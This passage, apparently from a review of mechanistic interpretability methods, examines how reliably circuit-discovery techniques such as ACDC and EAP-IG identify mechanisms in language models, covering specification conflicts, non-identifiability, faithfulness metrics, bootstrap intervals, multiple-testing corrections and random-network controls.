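These reductions don't measure how much each setting matters on its own, because settings can interact. Suppose a claim is "early" when two yes-or-no settings match and "late" when they differ. With many specifications for each combination, half of all pairs of specifications conflict, and half still conflict after fixing either setting alone. Fixing both removes all conflict. Similarly, the small figure for the seed doesn't measure how often changing only the seed would change the claim. The claims are also coarse, so many edges could change without affecting them.

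A separate analysis suggests that interactions between settings are important. Mahale used a variance decomposition to divide the variation in the logarithm of circuit size among its possible sources. The combination of ablation and corruption accounted for 78.8% of the variance, ablation alone for 4.4%, the threshold for 4.1% and the metric for 0.7%, with 11.5% unexplained. The metric, which has the largest effect on claims, thus has almost no effect on size. Mahale warns that regulators who looked only at the decomposition would standardise the ablation and barely improve agreement. That is true of standardising ablation alone, but fixing corruption as well might improve agreement considerably more, because their combination accounts for most of the variance. Measuring the conflict rate with both fixed would test this.

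#### Discarded specifications

The specifications without a circuit were spread very unevenly across the four metrics, each of which started with 3,960 specifications. The rule discarded 78% of those that used sufficiency (how well the circuit performs alone), 68% for logit difference and 63% for KL divergence, but only 0.3% for comprehensiveness (how much performance falls without the circuit). Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the claims instead of the intended 25%.

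This imbalance affects the comparisons even more than the totals. Comprehensiveness is the metric in 77% of the pairs that share one, so the 59.4% figure mostly describes that metric. The overall rate of 73.2% also depends on how many options of each kind Mahale included, and the narrow confidence interval of 72.5 to 73.8% does not account for that choice. The 73.2% rate would be the chance that two analysts disagree only if analysts chose among the surviving specifications at random.

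#### Comparison with random circuits

Some disagreement would occur even if the scores contained no information, so Mahale also generated random circuits of the same sizes. Overall, the random circuits disagreed less often than the real ones (67.7% versus 73.2%). This is an artefact of size, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP layer in the model and so always leads to the same claim.

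Comparing only circuits of equal size reverses the result. Real circuits then give different claims in 27% of pairs and random ones in 42%, so the scores do contain repeatable information. The averages hide a large difference between small and medium circuits:

| Edges in circuit | Real circuits: pairs with different claims | Random circuits: pairs with different claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
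| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Circuits with 10 edges make up 53% of the equal-size pairs and circuits with 10,000 edges make up 36%, so these two sizes largely determine the averages. At 10,000 edges, a circuit contains almost a third of the model and the claims can't vary, so their agreement isn't evidence that the scores are reliable. Claims differ in nearly half of the pairs of the smallest circuits, which researchers are most likely to interpret edge by edge.

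Fixing circuit size reduces conflict more than fixing any of the seven settings. Part of the reduction is automatic, because size is part of the claim. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only the dominant layers, 57% of all pairs still conflicted, compared with 27% of pairs of equal size. Researchers could therefore avoid much apparent disagreement by comparing circuits of equal size.

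The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it by August 2026. Mahale also tested whether the circuits succeed on the same prompts, which is relevant to whether they represent the same mechanism.

### Keeping the edges that survive every threshold

If the threshold is arbitrary, one response is to try several and keep what they have in common. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for graphs in which the nodes are features, learned patterns that stand in for the model's MLP layers. The procedure starts from one set of attribution scores for one prompt:

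1. Prune the graph with several pairs of thresholds, one for nodes and one for edges. Each threshold sets the share of total influence on the output that the pruned graph should keep.
2. Give each edge a stability score, the fraction of the pruned graphs that contain it.
3. Keep the edges with a score of 1 as the consensus circuit, and report influential edges with lower scores as possible alternatives.

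In one example, pruning with three pairs of thresholds produced graphs with 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges. The consensus had 625 edges and retained 78% of the influence, compared with 93% for the union of all three graphs. The 625 most influential edges from the union retained only 73%. The later version of *CIRCUS*, presented at ICML 2026, reports a consensus that is 1/28 the size of the union and retains 86% of the influence.

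A weakness in this example is that requiring agreement gives the same circuit as using the strictest thresholds alone. The consensus must lie inside the smallest graph, and both have 625 edges, so they are identical. The union is likewise identical to the largest graph, so the three graphs are nested. Without the strictest thresholds, the consensus would grow to 6,917 edges. Agreement is more informative when each configuration can keep edges that another would drop, as might happen with different score variants.

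Parekh also tested the consensus by setting a random half of the models' activations to zero, then restoring those at the consensus nodes. This recovered more of the right answer than restoring matched activations elsewhere (p = 0.0004), which is good evidence that the selected nodes matter more than the rejected ones. But nodes selected with any reasonable single threshold might pass the same test, so it doesn't show that the consensus is better than a single threshold.

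Because every pruned graph starts from the same scores, agreement between the graphs can't reveal errors in those scores. Every threshold may remove an important edge whose score is near zero because of saturation, or keep an edge that the method greatly overrates. Stability is the fraction of thresholds an edge survives, so even a score of 1 isn't a probability that the edge belongs to the mechanism. An edge that survives two of three thresholds scores 0.67, but adding three stricter thresholds that remove it would lower its score to 0.33 without any new evidence about the model. Parekh describes stability as agreement between configurations, not causal correctness, and chooses the cut-off without formally controlling the false discovery rate.

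## When two circuits differ, does the model have two mechanisms?

Two circuits for the same task can differ because the researcher used too few prompts. In that case the estimate is unstable, and more data will make the circuits more similar. They can also differ because of what statisticians call non-identifiability, meaning that several circuits meet the researcher's criterion equally well, however many prompts there are.

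Suppose three edges each add 1 to the logit difference on every prompt, and nothing else in the model affects it. The full model's logit difference is 3, and its answer is always right. If a circuit only has to give the same answers as the full model, any one, two or all three of the edges are enough, so seven circuits have a circuit error of 0. Three of these are tied for smallest, each with a single edge, and they have no edges in common.

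Each edge has an exact patching effect of −1, and a handful of prompts is enough to measure it, so the scores are not in doubt here. But the data don't determine which edges to call "the mechanism". A stricter criterion, requiring a faithfulness of at least 0.6, rules out the single edges and leaves four circuits.

A stable circuit may not be the only good one. If the three edges add 1.02, 1.00 and 0.98, a rule that keeps the top two will select the same pair in every sample, given enough prompts, and the Jaccard index will be 1. But the other two pairs add 2.00 and 1.98, compared with 2.02 for the selected pair, so they explain the behaviour almost as well.

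### Every circuit in a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for non-identifiability in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One of them computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output, which gives 18 connections and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible subsets of them. XOR has only four possible input combinations, so a test can cover them all and have no sampling error.

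Many different circuits computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit also had several valid interpretations, because different assignments of logic gates to the same neurons matched the neurons' activations.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for parts of the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. XOR can be computed, for example, as "at least one input is true, but not both" or as "only the first is true, or only the second". To test a match, they swapped internal states between inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

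These results prove that the usual criteria can't guarantee a unique explanation. They don't show how many circuits meet those criteria equally well in a language model, where nobody can check every circuit. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique, since one that correctly predicts how the model will respond to a change can be useful even if others predict it equally well.

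### Circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied whether circuits found on rare words and on common words do different jobs. For their word-copying task, they divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each word occurs in the models' training data. Each band had 703 words, matched for length, and a control condition mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. They ran ACDC on three datasets for each of the five conditions, which produced 15 circuits per model and 75 across five Pythia models.

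The table compares the circuits' edges and their accuracy. "Within a band" means the two circuits came from different datasets in the same condition.

| Model | Jaccard index within a band | Jaccard index between bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
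| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Replacing the words with new ones from the same band changes the circuit almost as much as switching bands, so most of the structural difference between bands would have appeared without the switch. In the largest model, the circuits share little more than half of their edges, but they work nearly as well on each other's prompts as on their own.

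The circuits also have a common core. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the edges that ACDC selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict, because in Pythia-1.4B those edges reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Circuits made only of edges found in a single condition got no prompts right, and only 1 to 2% of those edges recurred in all three datasets. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select.

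They also report that "band-specific" edges help other bands 81 to 97% as much as their own. But the test appears to have restored all of the circuit's edges outside the five-condition core, including many that other bands share. Adding these edges to the core raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, which in every model equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, yet a separate breakdown found that edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. The result is good evidence that whole circuits transfer across bands, but weak evidence about the edges that distinguish them.

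#### How much specialisation could remain?

Transfer between the bands was uneven, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% of prompts right on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands got only 72% right on the rarer ones. Circuits found on the rarer words score about 83% on those words, so the common-word circuits are not full substitutes. The common-word circuits are also about 17% smaller, and Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the imbalance to this size difference. That fits their results on subject-verb agreement, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the imbalance reversed in four of the five models.

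Each model provides 15 comparisons between a circuit's accuracy on its own band and the accuracy of other bands' circuits on that band. The comparisons are not fully independent, because they share datasets and circuits. If they were, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The measured advantage was 1.6 to 2.9 points and was statistically significant in all five models.

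Bayat Makou and colleagues regard this small advantage as an artefact of patching in corrupted activations, because it vanished under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. This argument holds for Pythia-160M, whose circuits still partly function under zero ablation. In the three largest models, however, accuracy is close to zero under zero ablation, so no advantage could appear. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was larger than with corrupted activations, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, but the results varied too much to be significant. Large specialisation therefore looks unlikely on average, but a small amount remains possible.

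### Would the tests notice two real mechanisms?

High transfer would mean little if every circuit transferred to everything. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow two rules, and the first token of the prompt showed which one to use. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt's earlier content and answer from a memorised table.

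Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads damaged copying but not recall, while disabling MLPs did the reverse, so the two rules really did use different components. The researchers then ran ACDC and the transfer tests on those six:

| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy after transfer | about 100% | 58% |

The score compares the right answer with the other rule's answer, so guessing would give 50%. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms when one relies on heads and the other on MLPs. We don't know whether they would detect two mechanisms that share many heads.

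#### ACDC and EAP-IG choose differently

When two edges carry the same signal and either is enough, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then keeps the other. Chen and colleagues measured this effect by changing only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer. On IOI, the circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run and 608 appeared in at least one. These results come from ACDC, so they don't apply directly to EAP-IG.

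EAP-IG scores every edge in the intact model, so its scores don't depend on the order in which edges are tested. Corrupting either of the two redundant edges alone has no effect, so a method that matched exact patching would score both at zero and leave both out. The same redundancy can therefore lead ACDC to find several working circuits, depending on the order, and lead a top-k rule to select a circuit that fails.

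Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the comparison with EAP-IG, using circuits large enough to recover at least half of the model's accuracy. The own-band advantage was still small, at 0.8 to 4.6 points. But these circuits had 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC's, so the check doesn't show whether small EAP-IG circuits are interchangeable.

### Do different circuits fail on the same prompts?

Mahale reached a very different conclusion from the large grid of IOI analyses. Two circuits with the same accuracy can fail on different prompts, so Mahale compared them prompt by prompt. Any two circuits gave the same verdict, right or wrong, on 60.3% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement that would occur by chance:

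κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015 and concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

Part of the conflict may come from circuits that barely work. About a third of Mahale's circuits have only 10 edges, and accuracy among the smallest was about 51%, close to chance for a choice between two names. More than half of all the circuits qualified under comprehensiveness, which doesn't test how well a circuit performs alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, mostly compared circuits that could do the task.

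This can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even among large circuits with an accuracy of 95%. Kappa may also be low because most of the compared verdicts come from different prompts. Mahale's grid has five random samples of prompts and two wordings, so only about a tenth of pairs share both the sample and the wording. If verdicts on different prompts are unrelated, a kappa of 0.15 among the matching pairs would become an average of about 0.015 across all pairs.

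A result from Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose agreement measures Mahale reused, suggests the same thing. Their kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band but 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. This is odd, because same-band circuits were found on similar words and should agree more. But same-band circuits come from different datasets, each with its own test prompts, whereas circuits from different bands can be tested on one shared set. The near-zero kappa may therefore reflect only the mismatched prompts.

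Even with matching prompts, kappa can be low for circuits that nearly always agree. Suppose two circuits each get 50 of 1,000 prompts wrong and share 10 of those errors. They agree on 920 prompts, but we would expect them to agree on 905 by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. For most purposes these circuits are interchangeable, although a researcher studying the model's errors would learn different things from each.

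Both findings could also be correct. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the settings fixed and varied the words, while Mahale varied the ablation, the metric and other choices that change what a circuit has to explain. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could score only the circuits that perform the task well, using the same prompts for all of them. Comparing the circuits' logit differences, as well as their right and wrong answers, would show whether they disagree strongly or only on prompts where the logit differences are small.

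### Accurate circuits with few edges in common

Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that differ by modifying DiscoGP, which learns which edges to keep. They added a penalty for reusing edges from circuits it had already found. On IOI in GPT-2, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both 100% accurate. They share 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.041), while two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. On the other tasks, the index ranged from 0.05 to 0.11 and accuracy from 91% to 100%.

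They explain this by the number of possible circuits. There are about 155 million ways to choose 15 edges out of 30, and if each edge adds a small amount to the output, many of these choices will give almost the same total. When the right answer leads by a clear margin, small differences in the total don't change the answer, so quite different sets of edges can perform equally well.

The criterion again affects how many circuits qualify. Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning, another learning method, with two goals. When the circuit only had to get the IOI answer right, the least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest index was 0.34.

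Chen and colleagues' own removal test casts doubt on their claim that such circuits are alternative mechanisms that are all active when the model runs normally. When they removed the first IOI circuit, the rest of the model got only 46% of prompts right, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, it should have kept the behaviour going. Either it needs the 96 edges it shares with the first circuit, or other edges left in the model interfere with it. In both cases, the two circuits are not separate working copies.

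The overlap also matters more than its size suggests. In 20 runs with the penalty, each IOI circuit had about 930 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Those 11 edges alone were enough to get more than 90% of prompts right. This resembles the shared core in the Pythia models, although separate circuits for each order of names can work without its three most important edges.

A circuit that works alone may also work differently inside the full model. Those three edges, which pass through head 10.7, can do most of the IOI task alone. But in the full model, that head works against the right answer by suppressing the name it attends to. It probably succeeds alone because it has lost the inputs that direct its attention, so it attends to all words equally. It then suppresses "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary", the right answer, ahead.

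### When faithfulness breaks down on single prompts

Comparing circuits prompt by prompt also requires a reliable measure of how well each one matches the model. Faithfulness is the circuit's change in the metric divided by the full model's change, so a small mismatch between the two greatly distorts the ratio when the corruption barely changes the full model's metric.

Wu and colleagues give an extreme example from subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. They measure unfaithfulness, the distance between faithfulness and its ideal value of 1. For one prompt, a circuit with 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but adding more edges raised it to about 80. If the full model's probability difference changed by 0.001, for instance, an unfaithfulness of 80 would correspond to a gap of 0.08 in that difference.

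The low value at 31 edges may have been a coincidence. A small circuit can match the model's output on one prompt while computing something different. Adding edges may then bring the circuit closer to the model on most prompts but further away on that one. Wu and colleagues therefore also report a "pessimistic" version, which takes the highest unfaithfulness at the chosen circuit size or any larger size tested.

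A few prompts of this kind inflated the average of ratios when Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit. In the invented example below, a single such prompt inflates the average, even though the circuit is close to the full model on all three prompts.

| Prompt | Full model's change | Circuit's change | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 21 |

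The mean of the three ratios is 7.63, which suggests a very poor circuit. Dividing the circuit's mean change by the full model's gives 1.97/2.00, or 0.98. Wu and colleagues prefer this ratio of means, partly because circuit discovery also averages the scores over prompts before selecting edges. But errors can cancel in this ratio. Here, the excess on prompt 3 offsets most of the shortfall on the other two. Summing the absolute gaps and dividing by the full model's total change avoids both this cancellation and the misleading mean of ratios, and gives an error of 0.5/6.01, or 8%.

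Wu and colleagues call the variation between prompts largely benign, because the raw gap between circuit and model tends to be smaller on prompts with a weak response. But a weak response also mainly reduces the largest edge scores (selective contribution scaling), so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total on those prompts. The huge ratios are therefore mostly, but not entirely, an artefact.

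## Which confidence intervals and tests are valid for these results?

A 95% confidence interval is valid if it contains the true value in at least 95% of repeated studies. Standard methods achieve this for an edge's average score with almost no extra computation. Claims about a whole circuit need more care because the researcher has searched thousands of edges to find it.

### A bootstrap interval for one edge

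Suppose a researcher has scored an edge on 200 prompt pairs, and the scores have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.60. The bootstrap gives an interval without running the model again:

1. Save the 200 individual scores, not just their total.
2. Draw 200 scores from this list at random, with replacement, and average them.
3. Repeat the draw 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 averages and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

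The interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.48. The standard deviation of the 10,000 averages, about 0.042, estimates the standard error of the original mean.

This interval accounts only for sampling variance, not for bias or the choice of ablation and metric. Bootstrapping exact patching effects removes the approximation bias, but the results still depend on those choices.

The draws also have to match the way the prompts were sampled. If many prompts share a noun, the researcher should draw whole groups of prompts with the same noun, or the interval will be too narrow. If the claim covers a fixed list of templates with a fixed number of prompts from each, every draw should contain that same number from each template. No version of the bootstrap can reveal something missing from the sample, such as a rare effect that none of the 200 prompts triggers.

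### A filter with intervals that are too narrow

Nikankin and colleagues use the bootstrap to remove edges with unstable signs. They draw τ datasets with replacement, each as large as the original, and compute every edge's average EAP-IG score on each one. With μ for the mean of these τ averages and σ for their standard deviation, the interval is:

μ ± 1.96 × σ/√τ

An edge survives if its whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on the positive or negative side.

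Dividing by √τ is a mistake if the interval is meant to describe uncertainty about the population. Each of the τ values is an average over a full dataset, so σ already estimates the standard error. With τ = 10, the formula gives an interval of ±0.62 standard errors instead of ±1.96, which contains the true mean about 46% of the time. The actual coverage is slightly lower because 10 runs give only rough values of μ and σ. Coverage falls to 39% with 15 runs and 5% with 1,000. As runs are added, the interval shrinks toward the average score on the original dataset, which the researcher could have computed directly.

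The correct formula is μ ± 1.96σ. With this formula, adding runs makes the estimate of σ more precise without shrinking the interval's width towards zero. The error makes the filter lenient. If the threshold is zero, more than half of edges with a true mean of zero would pass, compared with about 5% under the correct formula.

The filter can still be useful, because a benchmark score depends on which edges the filter removes, not on its coverage. On the validation data, it raised CPR, which is higher when the circuit performs better, in all six settings. But it worsened CMD, which measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, in four.

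| Model and task | CPR, no filter | CPR, filter | CMD, no filter | CMD, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, easy science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

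Unlike CPR, CMD penalises a circuit for outperforming the full model, so the two measures can move in opposite directions. When Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with integer linear programming, CPR improved on the test data in four of six settings.

Changing the number of runs also changed the results, but in no consistent direction. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice, CPR fell from 1.39 with five runs to 1.08 with 15, a worse score than with no filter. This is a practical reason to correct the formula, because τ should control only the precision of the calculation, not how strict the filter is.

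### Testing 32,491 edges at once

Even a correct test produces many false positives when a researcher applies it to every edge. At the 5% level, 32,491 tests would give about 1,625 significant edges if no edge had an effect.

Neuroscientists illustrated this problem in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis showed active brain regions because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the error with BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random. Some of its activations still appeared to correlate significantly with whether a film review was positive.

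The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 32,491 edges, an edge is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/32,491, or about 0.0000015, which corresponds to a mean about 4.8 standard errors from zero. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, however the edges' scores are correlated.

With 1,000 independent prompts, an edge will typically pass even such a strict threshold if its coefficient of variation is below about 6.6. The percentile bootstrap is a poor way to calculate such small p-values, because 10,000 resamples can't distinguish one in a million from one in 10,000. A t-test is more practical if the scores are not too skewed.

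False discovery rate control allows some false positives but limits their expected share among the selected edges. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth one with 0.05 × k/32,491. It then selects every edge up to the last one that meets its limit. If 500 edges pass, typically about 25 or fewer will be false positives. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. A version valid under any correlation makes the limits about 11 times stricter for this many edges.

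Researchers who want a list of candidates to check can reasonably use false discovery rate control. Bonferroni correction is better for a paper that interprets each edge separately, because a single false positive could then support a wrong explanation of the mechanism.

#### Why zero is the wrong comparison

Both corrections usually start from the null hypothesis that an edge's average effect is exactly zero. In a trained network, almost any edge whose activation differs between the two prompts will change the output slightly, so with enough prompts nearly all of these edges become statistically significant.

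Suppose an edge has a mean effect of 0.002 on the logit difference, with a standard deviation of 0.01. With 1,000 prompts, the mean is 6.3 standard errors from zero and passes the Bonferroni threshold. But if the full model's logit difference is 3.5, the edge accounts for less than 0.1% of it.

A better null hypothesis is that the effect is no larger than some minimum worth reporting, chosen before looking at the scores. If the minimum is 1% of the logit difference, or 0.035, an edge passes only if its whole corrected interval lies above 0.035 or below −0.035. The edge with an effect of 0.002 fails no matter how many prompts the researcher adds.

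### Selecting and testing on different prompts

The highest-scoring edges in a sample rank high partly by chance, so their scores tend to overstate their effects. As an extreme case, suppose all 32,491 edges have a true mean of zero and independent errors. The top 200 by absolute score would average about three standard errors from zero. All 200 would look significant at the 5% level, but only about 10 would if they were retested on new prompts.

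The simplest remedy is to select the circuit on one part of the prompts and test it on the other. The test then involves 200 edges instead of 32,491, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 4.8 standard errors to about 3.7. The second part also gives a fair estimate of the circuit's faithfulness, which the prompts used for selection may overstate.

Prompts in the two parts should differ in whatever the claim is supposed to generalise over. If both parts use the same 20 nouns, the test can't detect that an edge matters only for those nouns. Splitting a small dataset leaves little data for each purpose. The Capital-Country task has only 190 examples, so an even split leaves 95 for each.

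### Tests for a finished circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed tests for a circuit that a researcher has already chosen. Three of them check ideal properties:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of prompts. A circuit fails if the data rule out a rate between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's performance on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance on it.
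- **Minimality:** every edge should matter. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and measure the change in performance. Repeating this shows how much a useless edge typically matters, and they compare each real edge with that distribution, using a Bonferroni correction.

They applied the tests to two circuits in transformers built from known programs and four circuits that researchers had found by hand. Two of those four come from small transformers. The induction circuit continues repeated text, and the docstring circuit fills in variable names in Python documentation.

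| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring result is unclear because Shi and colleagues count the circuit as minimal in the main text but report in the appendix that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from useless ones. They could remove about 20% of the edges from the non-minimal IOI circuit and 50% from the non-minimal Greater-Than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

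The equivalence test uses only the sign of the difference between the circuit and the model, not its size. A circuit therefore fails if it scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt, but passes if it scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the rest.

The equivalence and independence tests are easier to pass with small samples, because a circuit passes when the test doesn't detect a problem. The IOI circuit outscored the full model on 24% of prompts and failed the equivalence test. With only 10 prompts, it would probably have outscored the model on about two, giving a p-value of 0.18 and a pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the tests miss real differences. A pass therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of prompts and an estimate of the difference the test could have detected.

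#### Comparison with random circuits

Two more flexible tests compare a circuit with random circuits. For sufficiency, Shi and colleagues test whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits, it must be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass at the 5% level. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even against random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so their faithfulness isn't due to chance. Passing against random circuits of the same size is much easier, since most edges in a model have almost no effect.

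The test for partial necessity compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. All four hand-found circuits passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit, and all but the docstring circuit passed when they came from the whole model. But for IOI and Greater-Than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing every edge in the model. This happened when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with corrupted ones but not when they set activations to zero, so the size of the damage depends partly on the ablation method. They conclude that removal alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

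### A bound on what the circuit leaves out

Testing the selected edges can't reveal important ones that the method missed. These made up about three quarters of EAP-IG's errors on the models with known circuits that Yin and colleagues tested. Kramár and colleagues provide an upper limit on the effect of any component outside the top of the ranking, without patching each one separately:

1. Draw a random prompt pair and a random set of components.
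2. Patch the whole set at once and record the effect on the metric.
3. Repeat many times.
4. For each component, subtract the average effect of the sets without it from the average effect of the sets that contain it. The difference estimates the component's own effect.

They then reverse the usual null hypothesis. For each unselected component, the null is that its effect is at least θ, and rejecting it requires evidence that the effect is smaller. A small sample therefore gives a weak bound instead of making it easy to conclude that the component is unimportant. If a component has an estimated effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, a one-sided test at the 5% level rules out effects above about 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.01, or 0.036. The bound for all the unselected components is the largest of their individual bounds.

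This bound needs no Bonferroni correction. If a component with an effect above θ remains, the overall conclusion is wrong only when the test wrongly clears that component, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The guarantee depends on effects being roughly additive, because the procedure patches many components together. If two heads compensate for each other, patching both has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Kramár and colleagues also use Welch's t-test, which assumes that the measured effects are roughly normal. They found this reasonable on inspection but suggest that a bootstrap may be more reliable. The bound applies to the average effect, so it can miss effects that cancel across prompts.

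In one test on Pythia-12B, the procedure found the largest missed component fairly early. In another, where nothing large was missing, the bound kept tightening with more samples. The method needs comparatively little compute when averaging over a dataset, since each run can use a different prompt pair.

### Intervals that allow early stopping

Ordinary intervals assume that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. Someone who checks after each of 10 equal batches and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of a false positive, not 5%.

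*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies confidence sequences to this problem. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The researcher can therefore check the interval after every prompt and stop at any point.

The simplest interval that stays valid without a sample size fixed in advance uses Hoeffding's inequality and assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1. After 2,000 prompts it is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 for a Hoeffding interval with a fixed sample size. A second method tests each possible value of the mean by betting against it. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the method rules out any value for which this happens. Its intervals narrow quickly when scores vary little.

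Asiaee tested the betting and Hoeffding versions on IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. The score was recovery, the fraction of the gap between the corrupted and clean logit differences that closes when the circuit's heads are restored to their clean activations. For the 13-head circuit, average recovery was 0.972, and the betting interval after 2,000 prompts was about ±0.005. The betting version needed 102 prompts to establish a recovery of at least 0.90, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,875.

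Even a certified average may support only a narrow claim. The three-head circuit, which contains only Name Mover Heads, had an average recovery of 0.964. Those heads act near the end of the computation, so restoring their clean outputs supplies the answer without the earlier heads that normally help produce it. The interval is valid for recovery, but it doesn't show that three heads explain the behaviour. Asiaee also distinguishes estimating a quantity from identifying the mechanism.

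The need for bounded scores also changes the quantity being estimated, because Asiaee counts recovery above 1 as 1 and below 0 as 0. If a circuit recovers 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the rest, the average is 1 before clipping and 0.75 after. A head that works against the right answer would score 0 instead of a negative number.

Confidence sequences are most useful when patching each prompt takes a lot of compute or when the researcher wants to stop early. For a fixed dataset that EAP can score in minutes, an ordinary interval is simpler and usually narrower. Stopping rules don't correct for a search through many circuits. Asiaee recommends dividing the error rate among the candidate circuits or stating clearly that the intervals are optimistic.

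### Controls with random networks

A researcher can also check whether the whole analysis produces similar results in a network with nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a general test. The researcher makes B copies of the network with random weights, runs the same method on each, and computes the same measure of fit. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of random networks that fit at least as well) / (B + 1)

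If the original network were no different from the random ones, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less would be at most 5% for any number of random networks, B. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks can give a p-value as low as 0.048. Running EAP on 1,000 prompt pairs for each of those 20 networks would take about 60,000 passes through GPT-2 small.

The paper's experiments use probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes for positive or negative reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random versions of the model at any layer. For parts of speech, the test could distinguish only the middle layers from the random versions. Comparing the probes with guessing had overstated what the trained layers contributed, because it counted information that was already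 available in the words.

The test is harder to apply to circuits. GPT-2 with random weights hasn't learned to favor "Mary" over "John", so its logit difference is almost the same on clean and corrupted prompts. Faithfulness is calculated by dividing by the gap between those two values, so it becomes meaningless when the gap is close to zero. A measure without the division avoids this problem, but the trained model could then score higher simply because it can do the task.

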